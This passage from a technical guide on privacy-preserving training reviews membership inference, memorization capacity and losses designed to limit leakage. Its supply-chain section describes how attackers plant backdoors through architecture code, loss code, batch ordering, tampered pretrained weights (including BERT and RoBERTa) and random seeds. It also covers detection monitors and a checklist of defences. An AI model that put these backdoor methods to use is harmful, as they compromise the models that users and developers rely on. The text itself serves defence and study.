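With two weights per example, the variances are equal and the attacker can only guess. With 11 weights per example, the variance for new records falls to 0.2 and the best attack's advantage is about 0.50. With 101, the advantage is about 0.80.

When the model had many more weights than examples, ridge regularization, a penalty on large weights that resembles weight decay, made it easier for an attacker to tell training records from new ones, even though it shrinks the predictions for both. Using fewer weights reduced the attacker's advantage, but it lowered accuracy as much as adding random noise to the larger model's outputs did.

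Tan, LeJeune and colleagues (2022) later reached a more favorable result for large networks in *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization*. They trained networks of different widths (numbers of units per layer) to classify purchase records, classify CIFAR-10 pictures and translate text. When they stopped training each network at its best validation accuracy, the wider networks made fewer errors but leaked more.

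In one experiment, training of each network stopped as soon as a membership inference attack reached a chosen membership advantage. Wider networks reached that level in fewer epochs but made fewer errors on test data. When all networks stopped training at the same validation error, the wider ones leaked less membership information. A large network can therefore be both more private and more accurate than a small one, but only if engineers stop training earlier than they would to maximize accuracy.

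The researchers proved that the same can happen in logistic regression, a linear classifier, on data with a few informative features and many weak, irrelevant ones. The ridge penalty helped in that setting. They also proved that a simple attack becomes nearly perfect as the number of weights grows if the penalty stays fixed, so the penalty has to grow with the model. They do not claim the benefit is universal, and their measure is an average over all records.

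Their explanation for the benefit is that wide networks learn the general pattern even faster than they memorize individual examples. On a different task, Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that size favored memorization. They trained small Transformers to divide numbers modulo a prime, a task with an exact rule. They also measured how long each model took to memorize random labels, and the time depended almost entirely on f, the fraction of the model's storage capacity that the labels would fill:

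epochs to memorize ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11 f)

Memorizing the labels takes about 3,100 epochs if they would fill half of a model's capacity. It takes about 37 epochs in a model five times as large, where they would fill a tenth.

As models grew, the time to memorize fell faster than the time to learn the division rule. Smaller models learned the rule without memorizing first, even when they had enough capacity to store all the labels. Larger models memorized first and learned the rule later, a delay known as grokking. Stopping a large model's training early on this task could leave it with memorized answers but not the rule, so the benefit of combining a large network with early stopping has to be tested on each task.

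### How much a language model can memorize

Capacity can also be measured in bits. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on random strings. These strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them well only by memorizing them. Each string had 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a token carried 11 bits and a string 704 bits.

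After training, the researchers calculated how many bits it took to encode each string using the model's predictions. A string took 704 bits to encode without the model, so if it took 500 bits with the model, the model had memorized 204 bits of it. They added up these savings over the whole dataset and repeated the experiment with larger datasets. The total rose until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

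Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. Estimates also vary with the method. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li measured about 2 bits per weight for synthetic facts, and Song and Ye measured 0.785 for random labels in their small models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes the range for language models as 2 to 4 bits.

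A model with fixed capacity has less room for each example as its dataset grows. Morris and colleagues tested this on real text with duplicates removed and fitted a formula that predicts the success of membership inference from model size and dataset size. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision and the share of members found. Guessing scores about 0.5 in their setting.

For a model with 1.56 billion weights, the formula predicted scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 with 18.9 million, 76.8 million and 170.7 million training examples. The measured scores were 0.96, 0.71 and 0.55. The formula was less accurate for a model with 124 million weights, where it predicted a score of 0.75 and the measured score was 0.66.

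At this rate, a model with 8 billion weights has a capacity of about 29 billion bits. If it is trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is roughly 0.002 bits per token. Morris and colleagues conclude that most modern language models are trained on too much data for reliable membership inference on an average example.

The average can be misleading, because a model doesn't spread its capacity evenly across its training data. The same 29 billion bits are about 3.6 gigabytes, enough to hold several thousand books as plain text. Ahmed and colleagues extracted almost all of one novel from a commercial chatbot, which is consistent with a model memorizing a few texts heavily. The formula also assumes a simple loss-based attack and data without duplicates, and it is of little use for fine-tuning on a small dataset, which a later section covers.

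### The weights behind membership leakage

If only some weights cause leakage, an engineer might be able to remove them. Fang and Kim tested this by scoring every weight in a trained classifier for its importance to accuracy and its contribution to membership leakage. For the leakage score, they trained a copy of the network further so that it still fit its training pictures but responded to other pictures like an untrained network. The weights that mattered most in this process were those that helped separate training pictures from other pictures.

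Only a small fraction of the weights scored high for leakage, but most of these were also important for accuracy. The correlation between the leakage and accuracy scores was 0.83 in the ResNet-18 and 0.77 in the Transformer, and above 0.9 in the main layers of each network.

This overlap explains why pruning unimportant weights is a poor privacy defense. Fang and Kim removed up to 90% of a network's least important weights and fine-tuned the rest. The network stayed accurate, but the gap between its training and test loss did not shrink. In AlphaGalileo's *New Approach Finds Privacy Vulnerability and Performance Are Intertwined*, Fang calls it "extremely difficult" to reduce the risk without hurting performance.

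Fang and Kim's alternative is to reset the most leak-prone weights, between 1% and 10% of the total, to their values before training and freeze them there. The other weights then train for 40 more epochs with a loss function designed for privacy. Deleting the leak-prone weights instead reduced accuracy, and further training could not restore it. Fang and Kim infer that a weight's position in the network matters more than its value.

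On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with one such loss function, RelaxLoss, was 77.1% accurate, and LiRA found 1.38% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. With the reset, accuracy was 76.9% and LiRA found 0.03%, but RMIA found more members, 1.22% instead of 0.52%. These attacks used eight shadow models, so the figures are rough, but Fang and Kim report that the method kept its advantage when LiRA used 128.

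The overlap may vary across a network. Fang and Kim (2026), in *Decoupling Generalizability and Membership Privacy Risks in Neural Networks*, report that a network's ability to handle new data and its privacy risk lie in different regions. This seems to conflict with their other result, although the correlation there also varied by layer. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) reports that leakage from internal layers generally grows with depth and proposes stronger protection for the deeper ones.

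### Confining memorization to removable neurons

An engineer can also design the network so that memorized text collects in parts that are easy to remove. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first showed why removal is hard after ordinary training. They trained a small language model on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 others repeated 128 times each. They then looked for the neurons (the network's individual units) that stored the repeated stories and switched them off.

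This damaged the model's performance on other text. The damage was smaller when the repeated material was random strings, which suggests that a model stores natural text in the same neurons it uses for general language. A proof for a simplified network also shows that gradient descent is biased toward this kind of sharing.

In the next experiment, repeated stories updated only certain neurons and all other text updated only the rest. The model learned more slowly because most of its neurons could not learn from the repeated text. Removing the neurons reserved for repeated stories also hurt performance, since the others had come to depend on them.

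Memorization sinks avoid both problems. Most neurons are shared and learn from all the text. The rest form a pool, and each document has an identifier that selects a few of them. Those neurons switch on every time that document appears, and only then.

During ordinary training, a model partly forgets the details of a document while it trains on others, then relearns them when the document appears again. The sink neurons are protected from this forgetting, so the details build up there and are less likely to be stored in the shared neurons. After training, the engineer switches off all the sink neurons.

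Ghosal and colleagues tested the method on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, trained on a large text collection mixed with repeated stories. After ordinary training, the loss on repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on unseen ones. Switching off the sinks removed more than half of that gap. The loss on validation text stayed as low as after ordinary training, and was much lower than after training on data without the duplicates.

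Removing the sinks therefore reduced general performance only slightly, but a substantial part of the gap remained, and a membership attack could still exploit it. The developer also has to identify repeated documents before training, although the method tolerated errors in up to 10% of the identifiers. The method worked better in larger models.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model also activates only some of its neurons for each input. Its layers contain several sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them, which reduces the computation needed to run a large model. However, the router learns its own assignments and is not trained to isolate individual documents. Ghosal and colleagues cite evidence that experts mostly specialize in simple syntactic features and often duplicate one another.

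A mixture-of-experts design does not greatly reduce memorization. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model with 32 experts had only 1.3 times less capacity than an ordinary model with the same total number of weights, although it used 8.8% of them for each token.

Mixture-of-experts models also create a privacy risk for their users, because the choice of experts depends on the input. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) reports that a record of these choices can reveal almost as much as the text itself, and recommends that operators treat such records as sensitive. *MoEcho* (2025) describes how an attacker who can observe the system's activity could infer a user's prompt from the load on each expert, and the model's answer from the order in which experts run.

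A mixture-of-experts model can also leak data when a server processes several users' inputs in one batch. If each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens, one user's tokens can affect how the model handles another's. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) shows that an attacker whose inputs share a batch with a victim's can use this effect to check guesses about the victim's prompt. Handling each user's tokens independently of the rest of the batch would prevent this leak.

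A mixture-of-experts model can leak information about its input through its routing, even when the input is encrypted. *CipherGenome* (2026) describes a system that runs such a model on encrypted DNA sequences, but the computer that coordinates it still has to know how many tokens go to each expert. Using only those counts, a simple classifier identified which of 16 groups of organisms a sequence came from with 54.9% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Adding dummy tokens to make the counts uninformative removed the leak but raised resource use 2.71-fold. A lighter form of padding cut the classifier's accuracy to 25.0%, and the system sent slightly less data than it did without padding.

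## Checking code, starting weights and randomness taken from others

Few engineers write every part of a training recipe themselves. They copy architecture code from public repositories, import loss functions from shared libraries and often start from weights that someone else trained. A supplier who tampers with one of these parts can plant a weakness even when the training data is clean, so inspecting the data will not reveal it.

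Most of the attacks below plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, a backdoored license-plate reader might work normally until someone puts a certain sticker next to a plate. Ordinary test data doesn't contain the trigger, so the model's test accuracy looks normal. Participants in shared training can also plant backdoors, and a later section covers how ordinary settings affect those backdoors.

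### Architecture code

An engineer who distrusts a downloaded model can discard its weights and train the same architecture from scratch. This removes a backdoor stored in the weights, but not one built into the architecture. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, using three backdoored copies of VGG-11, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. Two had conventional backdoors in their weights, and the third had one in its architecture. After all the weights were reset and the networks were retrained on photographs of 12 celebrities, only the architectural backdoor remained.

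The conventional backdoors disappeared, but the architectural backdoor still cut accuracy to the level of random guessing whenever the trigger was present. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only modestly. The attacker needed the victim to reuse the code, but did not need access to the data, the weights or the training machine.

The experiments used small images, and the attacker could make the model fail but could not choose which wrong answer it gave. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can choose the wrong answer and use any pattern as the trigger. According to a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), Langford's backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time after retraining on ImageNet, while the success rate of a backdoor stored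 in the weights fell below 2%.

Human reviewers often miss these backdoors. In a user study by Langford and colleagues, developers identified the suspicious components as backdoors in only 37% of cases. They preferred the backdoored version in 33% of comparisons, and coding style influenced their choices more than the backdoor did. Language models were better at finding the backdoors.

Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, repeated the study with 14 practitioners and two models that process both images and text. For each model, the participants compared a clean code file with a backdoored one. Eight preferred the backdoored file for the first model and ten preferred it for the second, and nobody raised a security concern. The researchers then warned them about a possible backdoor and gave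 them five more minutes, during which one person found one of the two backdoors.

The group was too small to give a reliable detection rate, and the participants had little time. But the task was easier than a real review because they received only the relevant files instead of having to search a whole repository.

Automated checks examine the computation graph, which consists of the operations a model performs and the connections between them. Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that their kind of backdoor needs a path from the input to the output with no trainable weights on it, since training could otherwise cancel the backdoor. A reviewer can look for such a path and reject any architecture that has one.

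Childress and colleagues report that graph inspection can find obvious extra branches but often misses malicious logic spread over several layers. It can also miss logic that a tampered compiler adds when it converts the model for deployment, so engineers should check the converted model as well as the source code. Formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a model behaves as intended, does not yet scale well to large models.

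Another option is to monitor the model while it is in use. Briglia and colleagues measured how much a model's internal state changes from layer to layer on clean inputs, then flagged inputs that produced unusual changes. On one model, the monitor caught 92.4% of triggered inputs and falsely flagged 9.9% of clean ones. On the other model, it caught all 500 triggered inputs and falsely flagged 2.6% of clean ones. They tuned the monitor to their own type of backdoor, and it can detect the backdoor only once someone uses the trigger.

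### Loss code

An attacker can also tamper with the code that computes the loss. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, studied an attacker who changes only this code and never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model. The altered code trains the model on a hidden task alongside the intended one.

They tested the attack on several models:

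| Model and intended task | Accuracy without and with the attack | Hidden behavior | Success without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, recognizing ImageNet objects | 65.3%, 65.3% | Labels any picture with the trigger "hen" | 0%, 99% |
| RoBERTa, a language model, rating movie reviews | 91.4%, 91.3% | Rates any review that mentions a chosen name as positive | 53%, 98% |
| ResNet-18, counting faces in photographs | 87.3%, 86.9% | Identifies four particular people | 4%, 62% |

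In the movie-review test, the attacker doesn't even have to alter an input, because anyone who mentions the name sets off the backdoor.

Testing the finished model is not a reliable defense. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov adapted the attack to evade one backdoor defense of each type they knew of, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 points. One of these defenses limits the influence of unusual training examples. It fails because the altered loss affects every batch, so the backdoor's contribution is not unusual.

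The tampering is easier to find in the code, but the automated tests in three popular code repositories checked only the shape of the loss (the dimensions of the output), not its value.

The hidden task also requires extra computation, which changes the computation graph. The researchers therefore propose that an expert check and sign the correct graph once, and that the training program compare its own graph with the signed copy at every step, because the attack can work even if it runs only in some steps. The defense assumes that the attacker controls the loss code but not the program that makes the comparison. Unusually high memory use or training time is a weaker warning sign, since both vary with the hardware and the batch size.

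### The order of batches

Stochastic gradient descent assumes that the training program draws its batches at random. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, showed that an attacker can damage a model by changing only the order of clean examples. One epoch changes the weights approximately as follows:

θ_end ≈ θ_start − η Σ ∇L_j + η² Σ H_j ∇L_k

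The first sum covers every batch j and is the same in any order. The second covers every pair in which batch k comes before batch j, so it depends on the order. H_j describes how the gradient of batch j changes as the weights move. Because the second sum is multiplied by η², the order matters more at higher learning rates, and the attacks needed a sufficiently high rate to work.

The researchers tried four ways of ordering the data. In one version they only changed the sequence of the batches, and in the other they also moved examples between batches. The table shows the range of test accuracy across the four orderings:

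| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News (news articles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Batches in a new sequence | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Examples moved between batches | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |

The figures in the last row make the image models look better than they were. Their best results came from the first epoch, when the attacker was still collecting data, and later they did little better than guessing. Reordering the batches had almost no effect on models trained on news articles. In another experiment, the attacker interfered for only one epoch, and the damage lasted for more than 90 epochs.

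An attacker can also plant a backdoor by choosing which clean examples go into certain batches, which may mean repeating some and leaving out others. On CIFAR-10 with one trigger, the attack worked 91% of the time when the attacker had access to the model and up to 68% when they did not, with standard deviations of 13 and 19 points. With a second trigger, the best results were 34% and 18%, compared with about 10% for guessing. The attack is therefore unreliable, and the tests used small datasets.

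It also requires more access than the attacks on architecture or loss code. The attacker has to control part of the system that delivers the data, such as the operating system, the disk or the software that selects examples.

Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness used to select batches came from. An engineer can do this by generating the order of examples from a recorded seed, the number that starts a random number generator. The training program should also log which examples reach the model. A mismatch between the log and the expected order reveals both kinds of attack, unless the attacker also controls the log.

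### Starting weights

An attacker can prepare starting weights so that fine-tuning them on private data exposes that data. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered pretrained weights so that fine-tuning would store individual training examples in certain weights and then leave those weights largely unchanged. The attacker releases the model once and needs no access to the victim's computer. Anyone who later obtains the fine-tuned weights can read out the stored examples.

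The method recovered dozens of training examples in all from ViT-B/32, an image Transformer, and BERT, a language model. It recovered some questions almost word for word. The fine-tuning datasets were small, and the victim had to update all the weights. The researchers did not test methods that train only a small set of added weights.

The alterations lowered accuracy, and some fine-tuning runs failed completely. Feng and Tramèr left the failed runs out of their results, reasoning that a victim would probably notice and try again with other settings. They also suggest that an attacker could hide the loss of accuracy by releasing a larger model.

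An attacker who can only query the fine-tuned model learns less, but can still determine with certainty whether one record chosen in advance was in the fine-tuning data. With a small network trained on CIFAR-10, fewer than 10,000 queries were enough to recover an entire image.

A loose differential privacy guarantee offers little protection if the supplier of the starting weights is untrustworthy. An epsilon of 8 lets one record change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to about 3,000. Engineers accept such values because they usually expect actual leakage to be far below the guaranteed limit. By tampering with the starting weights, Feng and Tramèr brought leakage close to that limit in convolutional networks whose other weights were partly frozen.

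A second paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), used altered weights to strengthen membership inference against image and language models. It recommends that developers publish checksums, short codes computed from a file that change if the file does. A checksum can expose a tampered copy uploaded under a trusted name, but it cannot show that the original developer was honest. An engineer with sensitive data therefore also has to decide whether to trust that developer.

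### Random numbers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest training provider can use the agreed data and algorithm and still plant a backdoor, by tampering only with the random numbers that set the initial weights. Even a customer who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers cannot efficiently distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

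The proof covers two simple kinds of model, networks with one hidden layer and linear classifiers trained on the outputs of fixed random functions. Whether the result extends to the deep networks in common use is an open question. If it does, a customer could test a classifier for adversarial examples and find none, while the provider could still change the label of any input by altering it slightly.

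By contrast, Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker cannot hide a backdoor this well by tampering only with the labels of training examples. If training can teach a model the hidden rule from labeled examples, a defender with as many examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights supported this. The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger, which may be difficult. The proof doesn't cover tampered random numbers or directly edited weights, so those need separate checks.

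Standard tests of randomness can miss a tampered random number generator. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes two attacks on randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an input to estimate how reliable a prediction is. An altered random number generator undermined these estimates but passed the test suite of NIST, the US standards agency, at its default settings. The paper argues that similar attacks could work against differential privacy, which also depends on random noise.

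Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several independent servers generate them jointly so that only one of them needs to be honest. The provider would also have to prove that it ran the training correctly, which takes considerably more computation than the training. These measures work when the provider only supplies computing power, but they are much harder to apply when the customer also relies on the provider to design the training recipe.

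### Evidence from real use

In December 2022, attackers hijacked a package used by test versions of the widely used training library PyTorch, and many users had to reinstall the library. Langford and colleagues also describe attackers re-registering the names of models previously hosted on Hugging Face, a large model-sharing site, so that programs loading a model by name could receive a different one. These were ordinary software attacks, and neither is evidence that anyone has used the backdoors described above.

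The closest evidence of attacks outside the laboratory concerns architectural backdoors. Childress and colleagues report that a commercial scanner checked 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and raised about 352,000 warnings of all kinds across 51,700 models. Some warnings were about structures that resemble architectural backdoors, but no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger them. The studies of loss code, batch order and prepared weights report only laboratory demonstrations.

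Tampered architecture code, loss code and starting weights are the most practical threats because the victim only has to download them. Batch-order attacks require some access to the victim's training system, and the attack on random numbers requires control of their source.

### Checks before training

1. **Pin and review the code.** Fix the exact version of every library and repository, including the code for the loss and for loading data. Review each update, and use automated tools as well as human reviewers.
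2. **Compare the computation graph with the published design.** Find the reason for every difference, because unofficial versions often differ for innocent reasons. Repeat the comparison after converting the model for deployment, and check the loss graph at every training step.
3. **Record the seeds and the batch order.** Choose the seeds and the random number generator in-house. Regenerate any random starting weights from the seed and check that they match, then compare the logged batches with the expected order.
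4. **Verify the source of the starting weights.** Download them from the original developer and compare the checksum. If the developer is not trustworthy, do not fine-tune the model on sensitive data.

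## Choosing the loss function

Cross-entropy, the usual loss function, works well, but it also causes much of the difference in a model's confidence between training examples and unseen ones, which membership inference attacks exploit.

### The confidence gap under cross-entropy

Cross-entropy, −log p for a correct label with probability p, keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training keeps raising p on examples that the model already classifies correctly:

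| Probability of the correct label | Cross-entropy loss | LiRA's score, log(p/(1−p)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 6.9 |

Raising the probability a model assigns to the correct class from 0.99 to 0.999 doesn't change the predicted label, and it lowers the cross-entropy loss by only 0.009. But it raises the score used in LiRA, a membership inference attack, almost as much as an increase from 0.90 to 0.99 does.

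Training pushes the model to be more confident only on its own examples, so its confidence on new examples rises less. Chen and Pattabiraman (2024), in *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing*, measured this gap on Purchase100, a set of shopping records sorted into 100 types of customer. The model's average confidence was more than 25 percentage points higher on training records than on test records. Their best attack identified 14.4% of the training records at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

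Returning only the predicted label, without probabilities, doesn't remove the gap. Overturning a confident prediction usually takes a larger change to the input, and an attacker can measure that change by sending altered copies. On CIFAR-100, the average change needed to alter the label was 0.342 for training pictures and 0.226 for test pictures.

### Label smoothing and the reconstruction of faces

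Label smoothing is the most common way to limit overconfidence. It replaces each training label, which puts probability 1 on the correct class and 0 on the others, with a softer one:

smoothed label = (1 − α) × original label + α/C

Here C is the number of classes and α is the smoothing factor. With three classes and α = 0.3, the label (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1).

With label smoothing, ten classes and α = 0.1, the target probability is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is lowest, at about 0.50, when the model's output matches these targets. If the model gives the correct class 0.999 and splits the rest evenly, the loss rises to about 0.82, so training no longer pushes the correct class's probability toward 1.

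Engineers use label smoothing because it often improves accuracy. In *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023) showed that it can also help an attacker carry out **model inversion**, which uses the trained classifier to guide an image generator toward pictures that the classifier confidently assigns to a chosen class. The attack aims for a typical picture of the class, not an exact copy of a training picture. But in a face-recognition model each class is a person, so a typical picture can reveal what that person looks like.

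The researchers trained ResNet-152 networks on two collections of celebrity faces and changed only the smoothing factor. They also tried negative smoothing, which raises the correct class above 1 and lowers the others below 0. With three classes and α = −0.3, the label becomes (1.2, −0.1, −0.1). A separate network judged whether each reconstructed face showed the right person:

| Smoothing factor | FaceScrub, test accuracy | FaceScrub, faces recognized | CelebA, test accuracy | CelebA, faces recognized |
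|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary labels) | 94.9% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 81.8% |
| 0.1 | 97.4% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 92.9% |
| −0.05 | 91.5% | 14.3% | 83.6% | 26.4% |

On FaceScrub, the attack already succeeded so often that positive smoothing could hardly raise its recognition rate. The effect was larger when a new classifier was trained only on the reconstructed faces and tested on the real training pictures. Its accuracy was 61.2% when the attacked model had been trained with ordinary labels, 71.0% with positive smoothing and 16.5% with negative smoothing.

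A toy example with points in a plane helps explain the results. With positive smoothing, the model was highly confident only near its training points, so a search for high confidence ended close to one of them, at a distance of 0.65 compared with 3.23 for ordinary labels. With negative smoothing, the model was confident almost everywhere except at the boundaries between classes. The search crossed a boundary after 53 steps and stopped there, far from the training data.

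Negative smoothing lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points compared with ordinary labels and by 6 to 11.5 points compared with positive smoothing. It also made the model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. Struppek and colleagues ran one attack against each model and did not design one specifically for negative smoothing, so an adaptive attacker might do better. They suggested that negative smoothing might also hinder membership inference, but did not test this.

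### Why softer labels can raise or lower membership leakage

Evidence is mixed on whether label smoothing, which makes a model less confident on its training examples, protects against membership inference. On Texas100, a set of hospital records, Chen and Pattabiraman found that smoothing raised the share of members an attack could find from 3.87% to 5.61%, at an FPR of 0.1%. Across the three datasets on which they tested smoothing, however, the average was 5.1% with smoothing and at least 6.08% without it, since attacks on undefended models found 14.37% of members on Purchase100 and 3.87% on Texas100.

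*MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR* (He, Li et al., 2022) compared six defenses on six image datasets and rated label smoothing slightly worse than no defense. Smoothing also slightly reduced accuracy in these tests.

A method called HAMP also uses soft labels and reduces membership leakage sharply. Chen and Pattabiraman, who designed it, combined three changes:

- **Very soft labels.** The correct class keeps the highest probability, but most of the rest goes to the other classes. The engineer sets a minimum for the label's entropy, which is high when the probability is spread widely.
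- **An entropy term in the loss.** Training also lowers the loss for any prediction with high entropy, even one that doesn't match the soft label.
- **Replaced output scores.** When someone queries the finished model, it returns the probabilities it would give to a random input, rearranged so that the classes stay in the same order.

The table shows the effect of these changes on Purchase100:

| Changes | Test accuracy | Members found at 0.1% FPR |
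|---|---|---|
| None | 80.85% | 14.37% |
| Soft labels | 81.75% | 4.76% |
| Entropy term | 81.10% | 3.39% |
| Replaced scores | 80.85% | 8.51% |
| Soft labels and entropy term | 81.15% | 1.86% |
| All three | 81.15% | 0.40% |

Across five datasets, HAMP cut the average share of training-set members that attackers identified from 13.48% to 0.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.46 points. The test was fairly demanding because the attackers knew the defense and trained their shadow models with it, but they could only query the model. Anyone with the weights can skip the step that replaces the scores and see the original probabilities. Users also can't see the model's real confidence, which matters if they use it to decide when to check an answer.

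The results for ordinary smoothing and HAMP are compatible because membership inference depends on the difference between a model's outputs on members and on non-members. Low confidence doesn't help if that difference remains. With α = 0.1 and ten classes, a large network can learn to give the correct class a probability close to 0.91 on almost every training picture, while its probabilities for new pictures vary more. An attacker can then look for values near 0.91 instead of 1. Chen and Pattabiraman give a similar explanation, that the model overfits to the smoothed labels.

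HAMP reduces the difference between members and non-members. On Purchase100, an ordinary model's predictions had an average entropy of 0.389 for members and 0.576 for non-members. With HAMP's changes to training, the averages were 4.485 and 4.490. The entropy term probably contributes, because it doesn't push training examples toward one exact output. Chen and Pattabiraman also chose HAMP settings that gave a small gap between training and validation accuracy, but chose the smoothing factor for accuracy alone.

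Softer labels alone are therefore not enough to prevent membership inference. By default, He et al. gave the correct class a probability of 0.2 and split the other 0.8 evenly among the remaining classes. Such labels have 91% of the maximum possible entropy with 100 classes and 98% with ten, which is within the range Chen and Pattabiraman searched for HAMP. The studies used different networks, attacks and measures of success, so we cannot tell from them which difference matters most. An engineer who uses soft labels should run a membership inference test on the finished model.

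### Losses that spread out the training examples

Another approach keeps the labels unchanged and makes the losses on training examples more varied. Under cross-entropy, these losses cluster near zero, which makes the examples easy to identify as training data. RelaxLoss spreads the losses out with gradient ascent steps, which raise the training loss. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mitigating Privacy Risk in Membership Inference by Convex-Concave Loss* that these steps can make training unstable and reduce accuracy. They designed a loss that increases the spread without gradient ascent.

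Their argument starts from the shape of cross-entropy. Suppose that a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on each of two examples. The average loss is 0.105. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 1.0 instead, the average probability is the same, but the average loss rises to 0.112. Cross-entropy is convex, meaning that its curve bends upward, so it favors similar probabilities over varied ones. A concave function bends the other way and favors variety. The convex-concave loss mixes the two:

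loss = α × (−log p) + (1 − α) × (−p − p²/2)

The second term alone averages −1.305 when both probabilities are 0.9 and −1.310 when they are 0.8 and 1.0, so it favors the uneven pair. With α = 0.5, the mixture still favors the even pair, but only a tenth as much as cross-entropy does.

Both terms fall as p rises, so the model still learns the correct labels, but the mixture changes the size of each example's gradient. With α = 0.5, the gradient is 0.56 times that of cross-entropy when p is 0.1, and 1.49 times when p is 0.99. Examples that are already easy for the model therefore move further from the others, which widens the spread.

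Liu and colleagues tested the loss on Texas100, Purchase100, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet against attackers who knew the defense, and measured membership advantage (TPR minus FPR). Among CIFAR-10 models at least as accurate as the undefended one, the best model trained with the new loss cut the advantage of a loss-based attack to 18.40%. This is 38% lower than the 29.67% under dropout, the strongest competing defense. The paper's figure of 62% is the advantage under the new loss as a share of the advantage under dropout.

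They also calculated a combined score for accuracy and privacy, in which 1 is best. With α = 0.5, the score rose from 0.273 to 0.487 on CIFAR-100, but only from 0.598 to 0.610 on ImageNet and from 0.858 to 0.868 on Purchase100.

The gains on the two CIFAR datasets may not come entirely from the loss. Liu and colleagues multiplied it by 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and by 0.05 on CIFAR-100, and left it unscaled elsewhere. Under SGD, this scaling shrinks the gradient of the loss but not the weight decay, so weight decay becomes up to 100 times stronger relative to the gradient. A fair test would apply the same scaling to ordinary cross-entropy.

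Membership advantage also says little about the people an attacker can identify most reliably. Liu and colleagues derive a formula for a loss-based attack when losses follow a bell curve:

share of members found = Φ((μ_new − μ_train + z σ_new) / σ_train)

Here μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the losses on new and training examples, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. z depends on the FPR and is 0 at an FPR of 50% and −3.09 at 0.1%.

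Suppose that μ_new − μ_train and σ_new are both 1. At an FPR of 50%, doubling σ_train from 0.5 to 1 lowers the share of members found from 98% to 84%. At an FPR of 0.1%, the same change raises the share from almost zero to 1.8%. A wider spread of training losses can therefore help an attacker who uses a strict threshold, because more training examples end up with unusually low losses. The comparison didn't include LiRA, so an engineer should test this loss against LiRA at a low FPR before relying on it.

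### The goldfish loss

For a language model, cross-entropy applies to every token of the training text, including each digit of a phone number. The goldfish loss excludes a pseudorandom subset of tokens, although the model still reads them as context for later tokens.

Leaving some tokens out of the loss makes long passages harder to reproduce. Suppose the rule leaves out one token in three. A 60-token passage then has about 20 tokens that the model never learned to predict there. If the model predicts each one correctly 80% of the time, it has about a 1% chance of getting them all right. The rule has to leave out the same tokens each time the passage appears, because otherwise the model would learn the missing ones on a later pass.

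The goldfish loss gives short secrets less protection. If it leaves out each token with a probability of one third, all the tokens of a five-token phone number stay in the loss 13% of the time. In the other cases, an attacker may have only one or two tokens left to guess. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that the goldfish loss gave limited protection to secrets of this kind in fine-tuned models. Their tests did not measure how well it prevents the copying of long passages.

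### Penalizing what only one half of the data teaches

The goldfish loss selects tokens without regard to whether the model is memorizing them. The target reference advantage penalty (TRAP), which Ustaomeroglu and colleagues introduced, acts only on tokens that show signs of memorization. It applies the TRA, their comparison of two models trained on separate halves of the data, during training, in three steps:

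1. Train a reference model on one half with ordinary cross-entropy, then freeze its weights.
2. Train the model for release on the other half. For each token, compare its probability p under this model with its probability q under the reference.
3. Add a penalty wherever p is too far above q.

The loss for one token is:

loss = −log p + w × max(0, log p − log q − ε)

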